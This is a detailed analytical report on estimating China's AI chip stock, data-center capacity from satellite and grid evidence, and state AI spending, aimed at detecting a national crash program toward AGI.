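
A lab that stops publishing still has to get chips. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and their sales usually leave traces in company accounts, customs data or court files. Analysts can use these traces to estimate how many chips a rival country has. Finding out who is using the chips is much harder, but it matters more for detecting a crash program.

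### Counting China's chips

In April 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, one of the most detailed public counts. It adds up four sources of compute in H100-equivalents, mostly through the end of 2025.

| Source | Central estimate | 90 percent range | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many early chips went to China |
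| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | How Chinese chips compare with an H100 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Cases nobody has detected |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Private cloud contracts |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and its competitor AMD report their revenue, but the number of chips can be misleading. The roughly 1.5 million H20s that China bought, which Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules, amount to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The H20 runs finished models well but is poor at training new ones.

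Huawei is the main domestic producer. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is nearly as many as ChinaTalk's total for all domestic production and slightly under 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites a lower estimate of 1 to 2 percent from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

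Epoch AI bases its forecast on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside a processor to keep it supplied with data. Advanced AI chips usually need this memory, and China makes little of it. Processors are less scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, China's leading chip manufacturer could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. An analyst who counted only processors could therefore overestimate Huawei's output of AI chips several times over.

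An estimate of China's chip output based only on its supply of high-bandwidth memory would also be too low. American analysts made a similar mistake about Soviet uranium ore in 1948. Epoch AI thinks half of Huawei's 2026 chips will use a slower kind of memory that China can make in quantity. Others will use memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. But Huawei designed the chips with slower memory mainly to process users' prompts, so counting them the same as other chips would overstate China's training capacity.

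Estimates of chip smuggling start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts allegations covering nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers it plausible that investigators have found anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the smuggling, which would put the total between about 375,000 and 3 million. After allowing for false allegations and making a second estimate from sales in China's gray market, it arrives at 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

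A single case can change these figures considerably. In March 2026, American prosecutors accused people linked to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment to China. The case led ChinaTalk to raise its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

Trade records offer another check on chip purchases. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Published models may also contain evidence. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes a study that found numerical patterns in Chinese models suggesting that developers had trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. These patterns don't prove smuggling, because the developers could have rented the chips abroad.

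Rented chips are the hardest to count. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents are available to rent worldwide, which is a very loose upper limit. The US government issued a rule in November 2026 to restrict such rentals, so older estimates may soon be out of date.

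A second ChinaTalk article under the same title estimated how many chips China needs for the AI services it runs. It calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20 percent of China's chips are working at any moment, which again gave a total of 2.8 million. The agreement between the two estimates depends heavily on that assumption. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

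*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an official Chinese government figure for June 2025 that equals roughly 800,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China is higher, at about 1.8 million. The official figure is some months older and may exclude smuggled chips.

### Why concentration matters more

Suppose one country has 3 million H100-equivalents divided equally among 60 companies, and another has 1 million, of which one project controls 400,000. The first country has three times as much compute, but each of its companies has only 50,000 H100-equivalents. The second country could carry out a training run eight times as large.

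A simple measure of concentration is the share of a country's compute that one user controls. The user is whoever decides which jobs run, even if someone else owns the chips. Google, for example, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but rents some of it to other companies, including the AI lab Anthropic. A Chinese analyst who treated everything Google owns as one project would greatly overstate American concentration.

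Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the share for China. Epoch AI puts all Chinese owners in a single category. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to specific companies, but not the 1.12 million it attributes to China. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers covers only 15 percent of the world total.

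The result also depends on which chips the analyst counts. A project with 100,000 H100-equivalents would control less than 6 percent of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk estimates are in China. But ChinaTalk also estimates that all Chinese developers together need to reserve only about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training, and the project's chips would equal 78 percent of that. The 78 percent figure is a much better measure of the strain on other labs, although it depends on a rough guess about how much training they do.

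Analysts can avoid relying on the uncertain national total by comparing how many chips the largest and second-largest users have. If the gap suddenly widens and the largest user has not announced any big purchases, its extra chips may have come from someone else.

Tracking who receives new chips can reveal a change sooner than tracking who holds the existing stock. The sample list of indicators includes one state-directed user receiving a quarter of the country's new chips over six months. At Huawei's expected rate for 2026, that would be about 110,000 H100-equivalents. The user's share of all chips in China would rise by only around 5 percentage points, but other customers would notice that a quarter of the new supply was no longer available to them.

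Some cloud companies might have their orders for Huawei chips canceled. If several of them lost deliveries while Huawei's factories kept up production, the missing chips would have gone to another buyer. But a manufacturing fault or a memory shortage could also delay every order, so the analyst needs evidence that the chips were made.

Working chips can also move from one firm to another. Contractors would have to disconnect and transport the servers, and the company giving them up might write down their value. An ordinary sale or bankruptcy would leave similar records, but it would be harder to find a commercial reason for several healthy companies to send servers to the same site.

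Large orders of high-speed switches and optical cables for one site are another possible sign. A data center that only answers users' questions needs fewer of them, because it can divide 100,000 chips into thousands of separate groups. This sign is less informative in China than in the United States, because Huawei makes up for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in a comparable Nvidia system, so even Huawei's ordinary customers need a lot of networking.

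Small purchases by military institutions attract attention but barely affect the concentration of chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia H200 chips reach Chinese universities through local suppliers and rented servers* reports that a university with close ties to China's military bought two H200s for its management school. The purchase raises questions about export enforcement, but two chips are too few to be evidence for or against a crash program for AGI.

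### What 100,000 chips could train

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision developers have commonly used for training. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 40 percent of that speed is a reasonable assumption. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. For 100,000 H100-equivalents, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations

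That is about nine times the compute used to train Llama 3.1, and more than three times the threshold at which China's draft export controls could apply to a model. It is slightly less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations used to train Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) cited that figure in July 2025, when Grok 3 was the largest known training run. Developers have probably trained larger models since, but they seldom publish the compute used.

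A run of this size would be poor evidence of an American crash program, because a private company has already done one. In China it would deserve more attention, since it could use most of the compute that, by ChinaTalk's estimate, labs there reserve for training.

Berg and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, considered a US government project that combined private companies' AI resources and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of the economy as NASA's budget at the peak of Apollo. They concluded that the project could have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2027 and complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

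Berg and Ho's project would have 270 times as many chips as the example above but perform nearly 600 times as many operations. Most of the difference arises because they assume that developers would train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. With the same assumption, the 100,000-chip run would reach about 7 × 10²⁶ operations.

They also found that combining the country's compute, even without extra spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. This smaller result may be the most useful one for an analyst, because a government could combine its compute without ordering any new chips, and an analyst who watched only purchases would miss it.

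The same calculation gives a rough ceiling for China. A single 100-day run using all 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the country would total about 6 × 10²⁷ operations, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. A real project would manage far less, because the chips are spread across many locations, and Nvidia and Huawei chips use different software and would be difficult to combine in one run.

Berg and Ho assume strong political support and enough chips, but acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Developers also need time for smaller experiments before they risk a run this large. A state could therefore gather the chips months before it was ready to use them together, which would give analysts some warning.

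### Stockpiles and refused chips

Chinese buyers have often stocked up on chips while they still could. Nvidia adapted two chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with the first American controls of October 2022. In the year before the United States restricted these chips too, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 of them. Huawei later built up stocks of memory and processor wafers. Any company that expects a ban has a reason to buy early, so stockpiling before new controls is weak evidence of a crash program. It would be more suspicious if one buyer stored far more training chips than its business could use.

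The H200's recent history is more revealing, because Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies wanted. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has more memory. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. By the end of May 2026, Washington had licensed shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*.

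In July, the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). An analyst who had counted licensed chips as delivered would have raised the estimated number of chips in China by about half.

That same month, Beijing was considering purchases of up to 200,000 H200s, less than half of what companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought officials wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips without abandoning self-sufficiency. By late August, ByteDance and Tencent had received the first deliveries. Each was understood to have an American license for up to 100,000, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case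 import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in licensed sales of this generation of products to China for the quarter ending 25 October, enough to buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the rest as sales, or the sources may be wrong.

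If the figure is right, Beijing was keeping out enough chips for six clusters like the one in the worked example. Chinese companies clearly wanted the chips, since an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. A government rushing to build AGI with little regard for cost would probably let them in.

The usual explanation for China's few H200 orders is that Beijing is protecting its own chip industry. Every H200 a Chinese company buys may be a lost sale for Huawei, and Washington could cut off the supply at any time. Nvidia stopped shipments in November without saying why. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also thinks China has ordered few because it is building its own chip industry, according to World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*.

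This explains Beijing's general policy well, but not why a crash program would go without H200s. Officials could have allowed H200 imports for one state project and made everyone else buy from Huawei. Instead, they reportedly spread small amounts among competing companies. That is moderate evidence against a Chinese program aiming for AGI within a year or two, but much weaker evidence against a slower program that would start once Huawei could supply it. The press might also have missed a secret shipment to a state project.

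A Chinese analyst could apply the same test to Washington. A government in an all-out race would be unlikely to license the export of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to its main rival, even if they were less capable than Nvidia's best.

China's distribution of subsidized chips is also weak evidence against a crash program. In June 2025, RAND criticized it as inefficient at a time when Chinese developers were short of compute. A project with top priority and one chain of command would probably have moved idle chips to the people who could use them. Beijing could have changed course since then. If complaints about idle chips stopped and companies began to complain that officials were taking chips already in use, that would suggest a crash program.

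### Training at several sites

A program could avoid gathering its chips in one place by dividing a training run among several data centers. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned.

Training one model across several sites is difficult because of the amount of data the sites must exchange. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it takes 16 seconds over a connection that carries one terabit a second. That would be a serious delay after every training step, since a step may take less than a minute. If the sites combine their results only once every few hundred steps, the delay hardly matters, though the model may learn less efficiently.

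Distance seems unlikely to stop Chinese labs from using rented foreign chips for large-scale training. ChinaTalk argues that communication delays probably do prevent it, but a reader disputed this in the comments, and the objection seems right. A signal crosses 3,000 kilometers of optical fiber in about 15 milliseconds. A lab in Hangzhou could also run the whole job inside one Malaysian data center and collect the finished model. A state with a secret program would have better reasons to avoid foreign sites, because the host country or the US government could inspect them or shut them down.

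Splitting a training run across sites within China would make it much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect a cluster only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a program could place 5,000 at each of 20 sites and stay below that threshold. No site would need an exceptional amount of networking equipment, and the largest cluster in the country might still belong to a commercial company.

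A program that split 100,000 chips among 20 sites would have the same share of national compute as one that kept them all in one building. But analysts would need to know that one user controlled all 20 sites, which they would probably have to learn from contracts or insiders. The sites would also need unusually fast connections to one another, so an indicator list could include a single customer leasing at least one terabit per second of capacity between three or more data centers. Cloud companies lease such lines to copy data and serve customers, so analysts would first have to find out how much capacity those companies normally use.

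## Satellite images, grid data and power-plant construction

A state has to power and cool its AI chips wherever it puts them. Commercial satellite images of the power and cooling equipment cost about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. An analyst can use the images to date a site's construction and estimate roughly how many chips it could hold, but they are much less useful for finding out who uses the chips and why.

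### From bare ground to operation

Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a well-documented Chinese example. Workers began clearing land there in three zones on 8 October 2023, after an official ceremony, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Free, low-resolution satellite images, taken about every three days, can show land clearing when clouds don't block the view, but at that stage the site could still become almost any kind of development.

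A building's shell narrows down what it could be, but data halls and warehouses are both very large, with flat or gently sloping roofs. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. At Horinger, builders had finished the structure of the first hall by February 2025.

Cooling equipment is a more informative sign than land area, because an AI data center needs so much of it. Cooling towers look like clusters of large round fan openings. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with grids of smaller fans, and these fans are usually distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel. Two of Horinger's three zones later had enough cooling for AI chips, but the third did not, so an analyst who had measured only the land would have overestimated the site's AI capacity.

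Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes two other features that help distinguish a data center from a factory. One is rows of backup generators, usually diesel, beside the halls. The other is a substation, which lowers high-voltage power to a level the site can use. In the United States, a substation looks like a gray slab covered in boxes and cables. Chinese builders often put it indoors, where only the cables coming out of the building reveal it.

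Analysts judge whether a hall is running by looking for movement and heat. Spinning fans leave colored streaks in satellite images, cooling towers may give off visible vapor, and staff park outside. Epoch AI concluded from such signs that Horinger's first hall was running by 11 June 2025, 20 months after land clearing began. In March 2026 another hall had its cooling towers but no vapor, and a crane still stood over it, so Epoch AI did not count it as running until May. By 18 August three halls were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts for computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

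Thermal cameras can also detect the heat directly, day or night. The satellite company SatVu claims its thermal images have a resolution of 3.5 meters, DataCentreNews UK reports.

The large data centers that Epoch AI tracks take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). Once a hall has its roof, Epoch AI assumes that fitting it out takes another 150 days, or longer if the cooling or power is late.

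Analysts get much less notice when a company converts an existing site. The developer Galaxy turned a Bitcoin mine called Helios into an AI data center. The mine already had buildings and a power connection, so software that compares satellite images over time had few changes to detect. SynMax's *Drone imagery confirms Helios 1 DC01 operational* reports that a thermal survey on 31 July found the first hall running, while an industry database still gave a start date of 30 November. SynMax sells this kind of monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in such examples. Elon Musk's xAI says it got its first Colossus cluster running in 122 days in a former appliance factory in Memphis.

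### From cooling fans to chips

Analysts estimate a site's chips in two steps, first from cooling to power and then from power to chips.

Epoch AI estimates cooling capacity with a model built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives the towers a combined capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. Lighting and power supplies also produce heat, so Epoch AI divides the total by an overhead factor to find the IT power, the power available to computing equipment.

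The second step requires a figure for power per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. The figure comes from Nvidia's server data sheet, so it leaves out the rest of the site. Epoch AI adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overhead at peak.

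Suppose an analyst finds a site with a total capacity of 1 gigawatt, or 1 million kilowatts. With the higher overhead, the calculation is:

1,000,000 ÷ (1.3 × 1.14 × 1.4) ≈ 480,000 H100s

With the lower overhead, the answer is about 560,000. An analyst who simply divided by 1.3 would get 770,000.

The type of chip makes a bigger difference. The other rows below take Epoch AI's ratios of chips to IT power at three real sites and apply them to the same 1-gigawatt example.

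| Chips at the site | H100-equivalents in 1 GW |
|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | 340,000–400,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 480,000–560,000 |
| The mix at Colossus 2, xAI's second large site | 840,000–980,000 |
| The mix projected for Google's Omaha site in 2028 | 1.6–1.9 million |

The highest estimate is more than five times the lowest. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the site's IT power will grow by two-thirds by 2028 while its compute more than quadruples, because Google's newer chips do more computation per watt. An American analyst who assumed that a Chinese site's chips were as efficient as Google's could badly overestimate the site's compute.

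Unused capacity adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI reduced its estimates for Horinger because only about 76 percent of the racks there were reportedly occupied. Even full sites rarely run at their limit, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity. A site that uses 700 megawatts on average could therefore have a capacity of anywhere from about 875 megawatts to nearly 1.2 gigawatts. A Chinese data hall might also stand finished and cooled for months while its owner waits for chips.

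### How good the estimates are

Epoch AI has compared its cooling model with other evidence. In the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, the model's estimates were almost exact. Where it had another reference, such as the number of chips, the estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so for an estimate of 100 megawatts, the true figure would usually be between about 70 and 140.

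These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. A fairer test would compare analysts' published estimates with figures that companies disclosed later.

The method can also fail badly when analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet a single one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

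Satellite estimates can still be more accurate than company announcements. When Musk said Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt, Epoch AI's image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Musk's claim was premature, but the cooling estimate was soon out of date, because Epoch AI put the site's IT power at 946 megawatts by late November 2026.

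### What size of site each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten compared what outsiders could detect at undeclared data centers above and below their satellite threshold of about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Seen from above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to hide, but not impossible | Noticeable unless the site generates its own power |
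| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers stand out | Resembles factories and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Resembles supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-meter container | Resembles millions of ordinary businesses |

Smaller sites are harder to find mainly because they can use the same cooling equipment as neighboring buildings. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A hall for 10,000 chips may cover 2,000 square meters. Only about 3 percent of American commercial buildings up to nine times that size have a cooling tower, so a hall that size with a row of them stands out.

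The 10-megawatt threshold comes from a single study with a small sample. An automated classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better.

Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but they too show only the outside of a building, and a rival can close its airspace to them. Monitoring electricity use usually requires the local utility's help. Satellites can photograph sites without anyone's permission, so they are the natural choice for a first screening.

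Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers, because the chip supply chain is narrow and a state could hide many small sites. They had in mind an international agreement with inspectors and registers. An analyst watching a rival has neither and must search for both buildings and chips.

Published catalogs of AI sites are too incomplete to fill the gap. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that its catalog covered 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30 to 78 percent, and most of its sites are in the United States. A suspected Chinese site's absence from the catalog is therefore only weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

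### Underground and dispersed sites

A state that put its chips underground would still have to get rid of the heat. The 130 megawatts from 100,000 H100s would warm the flow of a small river, about 3 cubic meters of water a second, by 10 degrees Celsius. The state could hide this warm water by releasing it beside a power station that already discharges some. It could also avoid drawing power from the grid. Scher and Thiergart point out that some naval reactors produce more than 100 megawatts of electricity, so a covert supply on that scale seems possible.

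Digging leaves traces such as roads and piles of rock, but an underground data center under construction would look much like any other bunker. Seismic sensors near the site might pick up vibrations from cooling equipment, though the operator could dampen them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that such sensors can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site, but not to search a whole country.

Splitting a program among many sites is probably easier than hiding it underground. Scher and Thiergart say that if a program divided 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each site would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and could fit inside an existing data center. They think a state could easily afford the extra cost of training this way, even if it were 30 percent. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese network, switched on in December 2025,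 that connects computing centers in 40 cities and supposedly reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single site. Introl is a data center contractor repeating someone else's claim, but fast links between cities would make it more practical to split up a program.

More efficient chips also make hiding easier. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in performance per watt by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the power needed to match 100,000 H100s would fall from 130 megawatts to about 50 after two years and 20 after four.

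### What the grid can add

A large data center appears in a utility's records as a high load that barely changes between day and night. Aluminum smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines show the same pattern. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Power measurements taken many times a second could reveal more. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause roughly once a second to exchange results, and their power use drops by about 30 percent during each pause. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explores how to pick out this rhythm, which might distinguish training from other work. The method has been tried only on simulated data center loads. Operators can also smooth out the rhythm with batteries, and may do so anyway to protect the grid.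 A meter on the batteries would still reveal it, but a foreign intelligence service would have trouble installing one.

Permit records are easier to get, at least in the United States. Diesel generators pollute the air, so a developer normally has to apply for an air-quality permit, and the application lists the number of generators and their capacity. Some applications also include blueprints and the owner's name. Analysts in Beijing can read many of these online. American analysts can find fewer such records for China, though a local government notice about a completed building helped Epoch AI estimate when another Horinger hall would open.

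A new transmission line can be an earlier warning sign than the data center it will supply, since a long line may take years to plan and build. Lines that end at a single campus are the most interesting. China also builds lines to carry power from its western provinces to its coastal cities, and these provide little evidence about AI.

A power plant reserved for one user is weak evidence of a crash program. American data center developers often arrange their own power supply because they would otherwise wait years for a grid connection. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island for 20 years, and the data center that Oracle runs for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, has gas turbines on site. A reserved plant would be more suspicious where the local grid had plenty of spare power.

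### Why a gigawatt is weak evidence

Private companies already run data centers on the scale of a gigawatt. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the IT power of Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana at 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 and Abilene at 824. The record for a single site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, the record would grow from 1 gigawatt to 4 in 20 months, so any fixed threshold for an "abnormal" site would soon be useless.

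China's known sites are smaller. Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. But China had 633 large data centers by 2023 (Hanso 2025, *More than Meets the AI*), and its companies now plan much bigger ones. DeepSeek is reportedly building a site of roughly 1 gigawatt at Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web, *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). TechNode (2026), relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the first 160,000 or more Huawei chips are for answering users' questions and that DeepSeek has no current plans to train on them, though that could change. The site may therefore be less alarming than its scale and DeepSeek's state investors might suggest to an American analyst.

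Power-plant construction in China is an even poorer sign of a crash program. By official count, China added about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity and 80 gigawatts of wind in 2024, or nearly a gigawatt every day, to supply factories, electric vehicles and air conditioners and to burn less coal. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts of AI demand at about 5 percent of the United States' power supply but only 2.5 percent of China's. On that basis, a 1-gigawatt project would need less than a tenth of 1 percent of China's supply, and officials would not have to build power plants specifically for it.

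### Features that would mean more

Military guards would be suspicious at a data center that a company claimed to run for ordinary customers. Satellite images can reveal fences, gates and vehicles, and perhaps air defenses. But a guarded site may be a military data center for logistics and communications, and a site without visible defenses may still be part of a secret program, as Iraq's uranium plant at Tarmiya was.

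Ordinary data centers can lack a publicly named customer because landlords often keep their tenants' names private. Epoch AI's *STACK Infrastructure NVA02* lists an 85-megawatt data center in Manassas, Virginia, whose chip owner is unknown. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 348 megawatts by early 2028. An ordinary American data center could therefore come close to the size in the sample indicator list, which includes sites that add 300 megawatts within a year with no known commercial customer.

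That item also requires construction in half the usual time, so analysts need to know what is usual locally. Horinger's halls took about two years from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch AI estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. A comparable Chinese hall that opened in nine to twelve months would stand out. xAI took 122 days in Memphis, which is a poor comparison because the building already existed, but it shows how fast a company can move without a government order.

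Of the three, priority over other electricity users would be the best evidence. During a power shortage in August 2022, officials in Sichuan shut down factories for days to keep electricity flowing to homes. If factories were shut down in a future shortage while a nearby AI site kept running at full power, an analyst might detect this from thermal images and the factories' notices to investors. The analyst would then need to find out who gave the order, since a provincial official protecting a prized local company might make the same choice as a national leader rushing to build AGI.

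## State funds and budgets

A state running a crash program has to pay for chips, buildings and power. Spending figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because Chinese governments announce new AI funds almost every week and American companies spend more on AI than either the US or Chinese government does. Analysts need a rough idea of what a crash program would cost before they can call any of these sums abnormal.

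### A yardstick from Manhattan and Apollo

The Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. Apollo took the same share at its peak. Berg and Ho calculate that 0.4 percent of GDP was about $122 billion in 2025. Their larger figure of $244 billion is based on all of NASA's spending at the time, not only Apollo.

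China's GDP in 2025 was roughly 140 trillion yuan, so the same 0.4 percent would be about 560 billion yuan, or $84 billion at 6.7 yuan to the dollar. That money would buy less computing than the exchange rate suggests. United Daily News' *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that a given amount of compute costs two to four times as much with Chinese chips as with imported ones. But Chinese engineers and builders cost less than American ones.

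Spending on a crash program peaks late, so an analyst who waits for the peak will get little warning. Apollo's spending peaked in 1966, five years after Kennedy announced the goal. The first estimate for the Manhattan Project was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, and the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. A German spy who stole the early estimate would have underestimated the program's eventual cost by a factor of about 15.

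A crash program could also cost far less than the yardstick. The chips for a 100,000-chip cluster cost up to $3 billion, so $10 billion would buy enough for three clusters. The sample indicator list therefore sets its threshold at $10 billion for one project, which is only about 8 percent of the American yardstick and 12 percent of the Chinese one.

### What the Chinese state has committed

The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which bought a stake in DeepSeek, has 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion when the fund began in January 2025). Beijing's semiconductor fund, known as the Big Fund and now in its third phase, is much larger. In December 2025 Beijing added a national venture capital guidance fund, which invests state money in favored industries and tries to attract other investors. Caixin Global's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries*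 (2025) reports that the central government put in 100 billion yuan and hopes to mobilize 1 trillion.

| State money | Headline size | Share of the 560-billion-yuan yardstick if spent in one year | Why it overstates spending on AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI fund | 60 billion yuan | 11% | Also covers robots and self-driving vehicles |
| Big Fund, third phase | 344 billion yuan | 61% | Meant for the chip industry as a whole |
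| National guidance fund, central money | 100 billion yuan | 18% | Also covers biotechnology and quantum technology |
| Hangzhou's compute vouchers | 10 billion yuan | 2% | Spread over four years |

If Beijing emptied all three national funds in a single year, it would have 504 billion yuan, which is still less than the yardstick.

Compute vouchers add little to state AI spending. If ten cities spent as much on them as Hangzhou, one of the most generous, the total would be 25 billion yuan a year. Hangzhou also pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry, according to American Affairs. Those payments suggest that the city government puts industrial uses of AI ahead of AGI.

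Research budgets are larger, but they cover every field. China's central government budgeted about 400 billion yuan for science and technology in 2025, but there is no reliable public figure for how much went to AI.

The largest totals come from adding up venture funds at every level of government. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that these funds put $912 billion into strategic industries over a decade. According to Wang, nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Together, these figures imply roughly $20 billion a year for such firms, or about a quarter of the Chinese yardstick. But the Stanford paper also finds that the funds operate all over the country, including in poorer regions, and that local governments manage many of them. Spreading money this way is sensible for creating jobs but poorly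 suited to reaching a single goal quickly.

### Why the state's share is a weak sign

In October, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend a combined $720 billion to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. They spent more than $515 billion of that in the first nine months (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Their yearly total has nearly tripled in two years (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*).

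This is about six times the American yardstick, although some of the money goes abroad or to things other than AI. Epoch AI's narrower measure puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, three and a half times the Manhattan Project's peak share. A Chinese analyst who applied the yardstick to the whole American industry would therefore conclude that the United States had a crash program, when it may only have companies competing for customers.

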